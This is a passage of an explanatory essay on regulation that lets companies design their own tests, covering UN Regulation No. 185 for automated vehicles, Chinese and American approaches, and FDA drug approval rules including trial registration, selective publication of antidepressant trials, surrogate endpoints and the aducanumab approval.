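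No. 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on management, safety cases and monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). The manufacturer's first duty is to run a safety management system, meaning procedures, responsibilities and records that cover the car from design until it is retired. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the January draft, adds that internal and external auditors must check the system periodically. This is management-based regulation, much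 like the requirement that American meat plants write their own safety plans.

The manufacturer also defines the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as the types of road, the speeds, the weather and the light. The manufacturer does not have to show that the car is safe outside this domain, so a taxi that stays in one dry city centre needs much less evidence than a car that goes anywhere.

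Within those conditions the car must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". It must obey traffic rules, must not cause collisions, and must try to make a crash less severe if it cannot avoid one. Sidley points out that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements for these duties.

The manufacturer tests the car in simulation, on tracks and on public roads to show that it meets the requirements. A driving simulator is a chain of programs. One may generate the street and the people in it, another may imitate what the cameras and radar would detect, and a third may calculate how the car moves. An error in any of them can make the car look safer than it is, so the manufacturer must show that the chain is credible. Under a change made in June, it must also document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

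The manufacturer's safety case consists of falsifiable claims about the car, evidence from tests and analyses, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. The top claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The authority examines the case, judges whether the test environments were good enough, and may run confirmatory tests. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, notify the authority promptly of critical events and send periodic reports. The car's recorder must store images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

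### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi that drives in a city by day and night at up to 40 km/h. The numbers in this example are invented. The company's engineers list hazards, including a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. For this hazard, they claim that the car will stop in time whenever a competent and careful human driver would.

At 40 km/h a car covers 11.1 metres per second. If its brakes can take off 7 metres per second every second, it needs 8.8 metres to stop once it starts braking. In the simulation, the software recognises the pedestrian and brakes after half a second, so the car stops within

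11.1 × 0.5 + 11.1² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 14.4 metres.

The engineers assume a careful human takes one second to react and so needs 19.9 metres to stop. They simulate a million versions of the event with different distances, clothing and light, and the car does better than the human in every one.

Next they repeat some of the versions on a track with a foam dummy. In daylight the results match the simulation. At night, with the dummy in dark clothes, the software takes 0.9 seconds to react and the car needs 18.8 metres to stop. These results differ from the simulation because the simulated camera worked better in the dark than the real one does. The company has to correct the simulation and run it again. It can also slow the car to 30 km/h beside parked vans at night, so that it stops within 12.5 metres even with the slow reaction, or give up night driving.

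The car fails when compared with a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and stops within 17.2 metres. The company might also be tempted to change nothing, because the car's 18.8 metres is still better than the 19.9 metres of the human driver the company chose for the comparison. Under a proposed text for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they define the competent and careful driver, and the guidance would not rank one approach above another.

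Road driving supplies what the track cannot, such as how often pedestrians really step out and whether they move the way the simulation assumes.

The authority's assessor then takes over. Under an explanation of this step that the European Commission proposed in April, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor may take scenarios from the system's description and the safety case's claims, and may test inside, at the edge of or outside the operating conditions. For the robotaxi, that could mean a test at exactly 40 km/h with a dummy in dark clothes, then one in heavier rain than the company allows for, when the car should stop driving itself. SAE International, an engineers' standards body, proposed that the assessor could also name situations missing from the evidence and request tests of them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A person pushing a wheelchair might be one. Another SAE proposal listed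 by GlobalAutoRegs describes confirmatory testing as a check that the manufacturer's own testing is accurate, which is a narrower job than looking for new ways the car can fail.

If the robotaxi hits someone at night after approval, the company must investigate the crash, report it, and use what it learns to revise its analysis of the hazard.

A defeat device would have little to detect here, because the assessor can vary the scene. But the company has easier ways to game the process, because it chooses the human driver its car is compared with, the hazards on the list and the conditions in which the car must work.

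### China specifies more, the United States cannot approve at all

The EU already had a more specific rule, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the type approval of fully automated vehicles. It sets the parameters that manufacturers and authorities must use for the relevant traffic scenarios, and criteria for judging simulation results. The Commission has still had to explain the rule, first in its *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (2024) and then in two additions. The second addition (European Commission, 2025) covers the tests that the approval authority itself should run.

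China also built on the UN approach and made it stricter. Its standard GB 44721-2026, published on 30 July 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. It applies to cars and goods vehicles that drive themselves, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), a summary by a European office that follows Chinese standards, says the standard sets requirements for specific scenarios and includes tests suited to Chinese traffic. Approval requires a review of the manufacturer's safety capability, an audit of its safety dossier, and confirmatory tests by a third party in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. The UN text makes confirmatory tests optional for each country.

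In the United States, by contrast, the law requires federal safety standards to be objective. A federal appeals court defined this requirement in 1972, in a case Chrysler brought over crash-test dummies. A test must give the same result when repeated under identical conditions, and compliance must depend on instrument readings, not anyone's opinion. A safety case cannot meet this definition, because a person has to decide whether the argument is convincing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, also has no power to approve a car before sale, so manufacturers certify their own cars.

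| | UN text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The manufacturer; the authority may add its own | The manufacturer, plus set scenarios and third-party tests | The manufacturer |
| Pass mark | A competent and careful human driver; no unreasonable risk | The same, plus requirements for specific scenarios | No federal standard for automated driving |
| Check before sale | The authority, in countries with type approval | Company review, dossier audit and tests | No federal approval; the manufacturer certifies |
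| Start | End of January 2027 at the earliest, for No. 185 | 1 July 2027 | No date |

The United States voted for the global regulation, but Sidley expects that the country will almost certainly not adopt it into American law. Instead, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving in July and may add a chapter on safety cases. The agency is taking comments until July 2027.

### What the carmakers object to

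NHTSA had asked for comments on the UN draft in January. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, supported the regulation but objected to much of it. It likes combining simulation, track and road tests but calls the rules on simulation "extremely prescriptive" because they cover the qualifications of individual employees. It wants regulators to judge whether a simulator's output is reliable and leave staffing to the company. It also complains that the draft does not define "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer could be required to test without end.

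The two complaints, one asking for less detail and the other for more, are compatible. The carmakers want the regulator to set the pass mark and leave the test method to them, which is reasonable if somebody can write the pass mark, but at the moment nobody can. The Alliance itself quotes NHTSA's statement that the data, methods and metrics for such standards do not yet exist. It rejects the competent and careful driver as a benchmark because nobody can measure it, and would rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk. Nobody can measure that either, although American lawyers know the phrase, mostly from dealing with things that have already gone wrong.

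Some of the other objections are stronger. No driver, human or machine, could promise never to cause a collision, since sensors get blocked and other road users are unpredictable. The UN text sets no deadline for reviewing a safety case and no way to appeal, and the Alliance says that no government yet has the expertise to review one in enough depth. It also worries about lawsuits, because a good safety case records the weaknesses that engineers found in their own car, and American courts could order the company to hand it over to people suing it. Engineers who expect that may write down fewer doubts. Protecting the documents from disclosure would remove this fear, but it would also hide them from people the car had injured.

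The Alliance's position on confirmatory tests is harder to accept. It wants these tests to have clear boundaries and not to duplicate the manufacturer's, and it suggests that an audit of the manufacturer's testing might replace them. The more exactly a regulator announces its scenarios, the more the confirmatory test resembles the old exhaust cycle, which carmakers knew second by second. Repeating the manufacturer's tests is also the simplest way to check whether it reported them honestly.

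### What safety advocates object to

Consumer Reports (2026), the American non-profit that tests products, sent NHTSA its comments on the same day. It agrees with the carmakers that a comparison with a hypothetical human is not enough without objective criteria. But it wants the agency to give priority to finishing enforceable standards. It opposes letting a safety case, however good, replace the existing federal standards, and it wants few exemptions from them.

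Consumer Reports worries mainly that under self-certification nobody has to examine a safety case before the car goes on sale, so safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It proposes that the agency evaluate them itself or require independent experts to verify and validate the driving system. The UN text already requires an independent review, but the Alliance points out that it does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants reviewers from a separate part of the same company to qualify.

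Colleagues would know the system well, but in the robotaxi example the mistake was an assumption about the camera that everyone in the company might have shared. An outsider would be more likely to question it.

Consumer Reports also wants better reporting after release. It says companies should state how many miles their cars drove, because ten crashes in a million miles is a much higher rate than ten in a hundred million. They should also report whether the car was outside its operating conditions, whether the system failed and whether a remote operator was helping. The carmakers want to keep existing American reporting thresholds. They complain that the UN definition of an injury, which refers to "medical attention", could cover someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. They may be right about the definition, but that isn't a reason to leave out mileage.

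In the organisation's survey of 2,130 American adults in December 2024, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for driverless cars than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted looser ones. Almost 80% at least somewhat supported a "vision test" to ensure that the cars detect people, vehicles and objects as well as a human would. The regulator would specify this test, which might suit American law better than a safety case because an instrument can record how far away a car detects a dummy. The test would have caught the robotaxi's slow reaction at night if the regulator had thought to include dark clothes.

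The FIA, the world federation of motoring clubs, is also cautious. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as a beginning and not as "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Adding tests or avoiding them

The wording is so general that two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different decisions. Delegates have therefore written a guidance and interpretation document, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a version of 13 November 2026 that went to the forum's session that month. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The document explains the requirements and gives examples of evidence but creates no new obligations. It could still influence decisions a good deal, because an assessor will find it hard to reject a manufacturer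 that followed the official examples.

Governments are also proposing changes to the rules, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) of the papers from an October drafting meeting in Sydney. Britain pointed out that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching check and some checks have no matching requirement. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed more exact rules for handing control from the car back to a person. The person would have to be in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately, and the car would have to keep driving safely until the handover was complete.

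The European Commission wants measurable criteria for which events a manufacturer must report, and indicators that reveal danger before anyone gets hurt, such as how closely a car follows the one in front. The Commission tested following distance on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When researchers compared a crash with a stretch of normal driving, following distance correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time. Near-crashes happen far more often than deaths, so indicators like this could reveal a problem long before a manufacturer's cars have driven 275 million miles. But cars driven by software may crash for reasons unrelated to following distance. A manufacturer could also improve the indicator by making its cars leave longer gaps, without fixing whatever they fail to see.

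In October the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an "AI management system" covering their data, the development and checking of their models, and later changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), this would remove the need for AI test procedures for each product and for a new approval whenever a model changes. Companies update their driving software often, so this could save them a lot of work. However, the authority would be approving the company's procedures more than the car, and a company with good procedures can still release a bad update.

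Japan raised a problem that neither approach solves. In some newer cars, a single "end-to-end" AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. In a conventional safety case, the manufacturer can argue step by step that the car detects a pedestrian, predicts where they will go and brakes in time. An end-to-end model has fewer steps to inspect, and after an accident engineers may be unable to reproduce the failure or find its cause. Japan has asked the group to identify the issues and then decide whether such cars need their own requirements.

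Simulation may spread to rules that now prescribe physical tests. Britain and the Commission have proposed using the approach of No. 185 to make virtual testing an optional alternative in other UN regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Delegates have not yet agreed on how credible a simulation must be, or on what qualifications the authorities that judge it should have.

### Who wrote the rules, and what nobody knows yet

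Carmakers were closely involved throughout. The drafting group's secretaries came from the American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for the Detroit carmakers; the international carmakers' association OICA; a Japanese standards centre; and SAE International. After the vote, the American representative thanked the Council for its leadership. In October OICA became one of two secretaries of the workshop that discusses how to apply the rules. The other is the TÜV Association, whose members are paid to inspect and certify vehicles.

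Governments cast the votes, and they needed people who understood the technology. The resulting text also includes provisions that American carmakers disliked, including the ban on causing collisions and the option of confirmatory tests, which a forum controlled by the industry would probably have left out. There may be more room for influence in how the text is interpreted, because so much depends on what counts as enough evidence.

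There are no results from service yet, because no authority has approved a car under No. 185 and the Chinese standard does not apply until July 2027. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in American and Chinese cities, but under other rules, so their crash records cannot show whether the UN approach works. Counting deaths will become practical once many approved cars are on the road. A fleet of 10,000 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 275 million miles in under seven months.

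## New medicines: the company designs the trial, the regulator sets the standard of proof

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but a drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medicine. The FDA's decision openly depends on expert judgement. Until 1962, companies only had to show that a drug was safe. Congress then also required "substantial evidence" that it works, after the sleeping pill thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States.

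The law defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. It leaves the trial's design to the company, which chooses whom to treat, at what dose, for how long and what to measure. The FDA then decides whether the result is convincing and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Makers of generic copies have far less choice because the test they must run is largely fixed.

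### What counts as a well-controlled trial

A company usually tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on a few people to find a safe dose (phase 1) and on a larger group of patients to see whether it seems to work (phase 2). Large phase 3 trials are meant to prove that it works. The trials on which approval is based are called pivotal.

The FDA's rule on such trials, *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (21 CFR 314.126), is meant to separate the drug's effect from everything else that could make patients look better, including "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation". In depression, for example, many patients recover within weeks without treatment, people who expect to feel better often report that they do, and a doctor who knows which patients got the drug may score them generously. The remedy is a comparison group. Ideally,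 patients are assigned to it at random, and neither they nor their doctors know who is in it.

The FDA's draft guidance for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), lists the five kinds of comparison, or control, that the rule accepts.

| Control | Comparison group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Patients who get a dummy treatment | Side effects may reveal who got the real drug |
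| Dose comparison | Patients who get another dose of the same drug | Two doses that work equally well look like two that do nothing |
| No treatment | Patients who get nothing | Patients and doctors know who got the drug |
| Active treatment | Patients who get an existing drug | Similar results may mean that both drugs work or that neither does |
| Historical | Earlier patients outside the trial | The groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the drug |

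A company can follow this rule and still bias the result in its favor. It can compare its drug with a treatment that doctors have abandoned. Prasad and Makary (2026), who were senior FDA officials when they wrote *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, concede that critics have faulted the agency's approvals for allowing this. A company can also leave out older or sicker patients, much as carmakers prepared their cars for mild laboratory conditions.

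The FDA's chance to object comes before the trial. It asks companies to discuss their plans early, and at the latest in a meeting at the end of phase 2, when they know roughly what dose to use but have not yet spent the money on phase 3. The agency's advice at that stage binds neither side.

A company that wants more certainty can ask for a special protocol assessment, which Congress wrote into law in 1997. The company sends the FDA the full trial plan with specific questions about the design, and the agency aims to answer within 45 days. If they agree in writing, the FDA cannot later reject the design unless the company consents to a change or the agency discovers a substantial scientific problem after the trial has begun.

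Amarin, which makes a purified fish-oil drug, lost such an agreement. Its trial enrolled patients who took statins but still had high triglycerides, a kind of fat in the blood. The agreed measure of success was the triglyceride level, and the drug lowered it. But in October 2013 the FDA withdrew the agreement. Other drugs had lowered triglycerides in large trials without preventing heart attacks, so a lower level was weaker evidence of benefit than the FDA had thought. Amarin had to wait for a longer trial of about 8,000 patients that counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths. In 2018 it reported 25% fewer of these events, although critics suspect that the placebo, mineral oil, harmed the control group and so made the drug look more effective than it was.

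### Fixing the analysis in advance

Choosing the design gives a company some power over the result, but choosing the analysis after seeing the data would give it much more. Suppose a useless antidepressant goes through one trial. The company measures depression on three questionnaires, at two dates, and can handle patients who drop out in two ways. That makes twelve possible analyses. By the usual standard, a drug passes if a result this good would occur by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. If the twelve analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would favour the useless drug would be

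1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 0.26.

The twelve results would overlap, so the true figure is lower but still far above 2.5%. This is the same problem as the 40% chance of a false pass from picking the best of ten tests, except that here the company needs only one trial.

The FDA removes most of this freedom by making the company commit to its methods before the trial. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) describes the procedure. Before a trial that will support an application, the company must register it with the FDA and state exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. Afterwards it must report the results by those methods, whatever the outcome, and hand over the raw data so that FDA statisticians can repeat the calculations. This fixes the main measure of success, called the primary endpoint, in advance and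 returns the chance of a false pass on it to 2.5%.

The regulator can require a trial plan without knowing in advance how to test every product, as it would need to for a fixed exhaust test. The company can still invent a new kind of trial, as long as it does so before it sees the results. But a plan does not correct a badly chosen control or endpoint, and it limits the role of chance only within one trial.

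### What the FDA saw and what doctors read

Medical journals were less strict than the FDA, so Turner and his colleagues could compare published results with the agency's reviews. They collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. Then they searched the journals for each trial and wrote to the manufacturer when they could not find it.

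The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36, which were negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were presented as negative or questionable. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files.

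In the 11 misleading articles, the drug had failed on its primary endpoint. Nine left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result. The published results also exaggerated how well the drugs work. The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, and the published figure was higher for all 12 drugs.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the failed trials or editors had rejected them. This matters less for the choice of tests, because the companies and patients were the same, and the only difference was whether a regulator with the power to refuse approval had seen the plan first.

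Fourteen years later, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA again judged half of them positive, and all 15 of those had been published. Journals openly reported 7 of the 15 failures (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs after a slight recount. Published results still exaggerated the drugs' advantage, but by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

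In between, the US government had opened a public registry of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Leading journals announced in 2004 that they would refuse trials that had not been registered in advance, and Congress made registration compulsory for many trials in 2007. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity had also put antidepressants under unusual scrutiny. The government had also done little to enforce the 2007 law, leaving more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

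The sample is also small. All eight badly reported failures came from two drugs, desvenlafaxine and vilazodone, while the two newest drugs had none. The improvement may therefore depend on a few companies' reporting practices.

Two of the desvenlafaxine trials show how changing the analysis can turn a failure into a success. Both had failed under the planned analysis, which used each dropout's last recorded score as the final one. The company published them as a single combined study that handled dropouts by another method, and in that analysis the drug beat the placebo. Merging the trials would not have been enough. When Turner and colleagues combined the planned results, they found a difference that would arise by chance about 27% of the time if the drug had no effect. Many statisticians prefer the second method, but the company highlighted it only after the planned one had failed.

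Vilazodone exposes a weakness in the FDA's own procedure. The agency had long expected two successful trials, and vilazodone had two. It also had five failures, which the FDA knew about and journals never published. The chance that a useless drug passes at least two trials out of seven is

1 − 0.975⁷ − 7 × 0.025 × 0.975⁶ ≈ 0.012,

or about 120 in 10,000. For a useless drug that gets only two trials and must pass both, it is 6 in 10,000. So a rule that counts successes without counting attempts is about twenty times weaker than it looks. This does not mean that vilazodone is useless, since both successful trials used 40 milligrams a day and most of the failures tested other doses. A company that learns the right dose by failing looks the same on paper as one that keeps trying until it gets lucky.

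### Why heart trials stopped succeeding

If companies and researchers had been choosing favourable results, forcing them to declare their endpoints should make successes rarer. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found such a drop in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an American government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

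Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the main result, nearly half of the trials could have reported success, not far from the old rate of 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the decline in successful trials. Testing newer drugs against good existing treatments instead of placebos would have made success harder, but the share of trials with a placebo group barely changed (60% before and 64% after). Companies' involvement is also an unlikely cause, because 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support, which normally makes favorable results more likely. Unpublished failures do not explain the decline, since researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, and hiding failures would have raised the later success rate. Kaplan and Irvin accept better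 care for all heart patients as a possible cause, because it leaves a new drug less to improve.

Their list of trials suggests another explanation. About 16 of the 30 early trials judged success by an indirect measure, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, but only about four of the later ones did. Lowering blood pressure is easier than preventing deaths. This doesn't explain the whole drop, because successes also fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks.

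Timing is a bigger problem for the registration theory. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist, so their researchers registered them partway through. Registration could still have stopped them from switching endpoints at the end, but it cannot have influenced the trials' design. The institute had also become more closely involved in running its trials, which may have had the same effect as registration.

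Very large trials also tend to have less favourable results than the smaller trials that precede them, according to *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 such trials. Only 33 of the 120 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study cannot show cause. Registration probably explains part of the fall from 57% to 8%, and the antidepressant studies make that more believable because they compare two accounts of the same trials. But the fall is too large to credit to registration alone.

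### What the accepted endpoint does to research

The FDA's greatest influence on innovation may come from what it accepts as proof of benefit. For most cancers, a company has to show that patients live longer. Showing this takes much more time when patients already live for many years, so drugs for early cancer are slower to test than drugs for late cancer.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials. A company paid for the first, which treated men whose cancer had spread, followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years. The US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the second, which treated men whose cancer had not spread, followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took eighteen years.

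A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file when they discover the compound. An 18-year trial that began on the day of filing would leave two years to sell the drug without competition, plus up to five that American law can restore. Managers may also care too much about quick returns, and Budish and his colleagues cannot say whether this or the patent limit matters more.

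Researchers who counted cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 found, as they expected, more trials for patients who were likely to die sooner. Almost 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom survive for five years. About 6,000 trials enrolled patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. Only about 500 trials were for preventing cancer.

These numbers alone don't prove that the endpoint is the cause, since researchers may have fewer good ideas about early cancer. The economists therefore looked at blood cancers, for which the FDA has accepted surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood counts that stand in for survival and are available sooner. Among cancers that could use such endpoints, research did not decline as patients' survival lengthened. Private funders also avoided long projects more than public funders did. All six drugs approved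 for preventing cancer had used surrogate endpoints or relied on publicly funded trials.

Budish and his colleagues used blood cancers to estimate how much more research other cancers would have attracted if their trials had been shorter. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost 890,000 years of life because of the delay. The estimate assumes that research on other cancers would respond to shorter trials as research on blood cancers did, and that their surrogate endpoints would be equally good.

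That second assumption can fail badly. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, one of the heart trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list, heart attack patients took drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did so, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, against 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The surrogate did predict survival with imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it normalised blood counts. Deaths from that leukaemia then fell sharply, a change that Prasad and Makary point to in national statistics. A surrogate can speed up useful research, but somebody has to check that it predicts what patients care about, and the company selling the drug has little reason to check thoroughly.

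Evidence from medical devices suggests that written test methods can help innovators too. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the FDA waits 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the companies that follow it. She estimates that a delay this long adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing such a device to market. The technology's novelty had little to do with the wait, but the wait became meaningfully shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for evaluating that kind of device.

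This weakens the usual argument that letting firms choose their own tests favours innovation. A pioneer has the most freedom but waits longer, because it and the agency have to work out what will count as proof, and its competitors then benefit from the answer. Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if only large ones can afford the wait. Writing guidelines earlier would help, but the FDA would have to do so before seeing the first device, when it knows least about what to ask for.

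### Aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the American company Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen had run two phase 3 trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,600 patients. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up as plaques in the brains of people with the disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail.

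It then added data that had come in during the three months after the interim analysis. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose now declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo. In ENGAGE, they declined 2% faster. Biogen argued that EMERGE was the better guide, because more of its patients had received the full high dose after a change to the protocol midway through. That may be true, but Biogen looked for the explanation once it knew which trial had succeeded. If a company may rely on whichever of two trials succeeds, a useless drug passes with a probability of

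1 − 0.975² ≈ 0.049,

or 490 in 10,000, instead of the 6 in 10,000 that two trials should give.

An FDA statistician who reviewed the application thought the evidence was insufficient. In November 2020 the agency asked its panel of outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug works. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. Officials told the panel they were not using amyloid as a surrogate.

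Seven months later the FDA granted Biogen's drug accelerated approval, a route for serious diseases. Under this route, a surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but the company must run another trial after the drug goes on sale. Biogen had until 2030 to finish that trial. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

Two House committees spent 18 months investigating the FDA's approval of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, and their staff published the findings as *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). PBS's *FDA criticized for working too closely with biotech company* reports that investigators reviewed about 500,000 documents and counted at least 115 meetings, calls and emails between the FDA and Biogen about the drug. Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022) reports that these contacts took place from July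 2019 and that the agency had not properly documented all of them. The FDA and Biogen also jointly wrote the briefing document for the agency's advisers, which did not adequately reflect the disagreement inside the FDA. The agency reviewed the drug under the ordinary approval standard for nine months, then abruptly switched to the accelerated one.

Frequent contact isn't improper in itself. It includes end-of-phase-2 meetings, and the FDA said in its defence that talking to companies often is part of its job. The jointly written document is more serious, because the advisers were meant to check the company's case independently and the company had helped write what they read. The committees' evidence supports a charge of capture in this one decision better than any of the car cases does, because it shows officials working on the company's side of an argument with their own colleagues.

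There are other explanations for the approval. Patients' organisations had campaigned hard for it, no existing drug slowed the disease, and some officials believed in the amyloid theory. Two later drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, have slowed decline modestly in large trials, so the surrogate had some basis. But officials accepted it only after the planned test had proved inconclusive.

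Other institutions limited the damage. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year, a price the congressional investigators called unjustifiably high, but halved it within months. The European medicines regulator's expert committee reviewed the same evidence and recommended against approval. In 2022 Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024, before finishing the trial the FDA had required.

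### One trial or two

The FDA has since made it easier to win approval with a single trial. The law has allowed this since 1997 if there is also "confirmatory evidence", such as trials of the same drug in a related disease or laboratory proof of how the drug works. The company, not the regulator, supplies this evidence. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced that one trial with such evidence would become the default. A pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years. They expect the change to produce a surge in new drugs.

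In practice the change is smaller than it sounds. More than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had only one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. Under the draft guidance that followed in June, the FDA also generally expects a single trial either to be backed by strong confirmatory evidence, usually from related well-controlled trials, or to be "highly persuasive" by itself. It may still ask for two trials, for instance when the first leaves out many of the people who would take the drug. The draft does not bind the agency or companies, and Goodwin's *FDA revises draft guidance on substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026) gives 22 September as the deadline for comments.

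Prasad and Makary accept that a useless drug passes one trial 250 times in 10,000 and two trials 6 times, but they argue that companies no longer test useless drugs at random, because they understand the biology much better than they once did. The strength of this argument depends on what share of the drugs entering final trials work. Suppose companies take 1,000 drugs into final trials, 100 of them work, and a working drug passes a trial 90% of the time. With one trial each, 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the approved drugs do nothing. With two trials, 81 good drugs pass and fewer than one useless one. If 500 of the 1,000 work, 450 good drugs and about 12 useless ones pass a single trial, which many patients might accept to get medicines sooner.

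The FDA accepts this reasoning in its draft. Where it has little prior reason to think that a drug works, it may require a stricter significance threshold than 2.5%. But a single trial that was as hard to pass by luck as both of two ordinary trials would save time and administration but hardly any patients, because it would need about 1.9 times as many as one ordinary trial.

A second trial can also guard against flaws in the first one's design, as well as against chance. Two trials with the same design share its flaws, so the FDA prefers two different ones. A diabetes drug, for example, might be tested first on people who only diet and exercise and then on people who already take other medicines. Prasad and Makary have a fair point that two bad trials prove less than one good one, and that reviewers can examine a single trial more closely. But with enough time, reviewers could examine two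 trials closely as well.

According to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills calls for the same rigorous standard for every product and raises the concern that officials will apply it selectively.

Alzheimer's disease is a hard case for the new default because so few treatments have worked. Kaplan and Irvin mention 221 candidates, none of which had shown a benefit on its declared primary outcome in a registered trial against placebo. Under a one-trial rule, Biogen might have run only EMERGE. It would then have had a positive result and a plausible mechanism, the removal of amyloid, with no ENGAGE result to contradict them. The FDA could still have found the result too weak or demanded a second trial, but its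 advisers would have had much less reason to vote no.

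## Generic medicines and animal tests: one fixed method kept, one dropped

A company developing a new drug designs its own trials, but a company copying an old one has little to design. Since 1984, American law has let makers of generic drugs skip the clinical trials required for the original. They must instead show that the copy is bioequivalent, meaning that its active ingredient reaches the blood at the same rate and in the same amount as the original's. If it does, the FDA assumes that the copy will have the same effects. By 2008, generics accounted for 69% of American prescriptions and 16% of prescription spending.

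The FDA specifies how makers of generic medicines must show bioequivalence, and it has kept that test. American law also required companies to test new drugs on animals before giving them to people, until Congress dropped the requirement in 2022.

### Two pills in the same person

Davit, Nwakama and colleagues (2009) describe the procedure in *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs*. A company usually recruits 24 to 36 healthy adults. Each takes a single dose of one product, normally after fasting overnight, and laboratory staff measure the drug in their blood over the following hours. Each volunteer later takes the other product. Because everyone takes both, differences between people largely cancel out.

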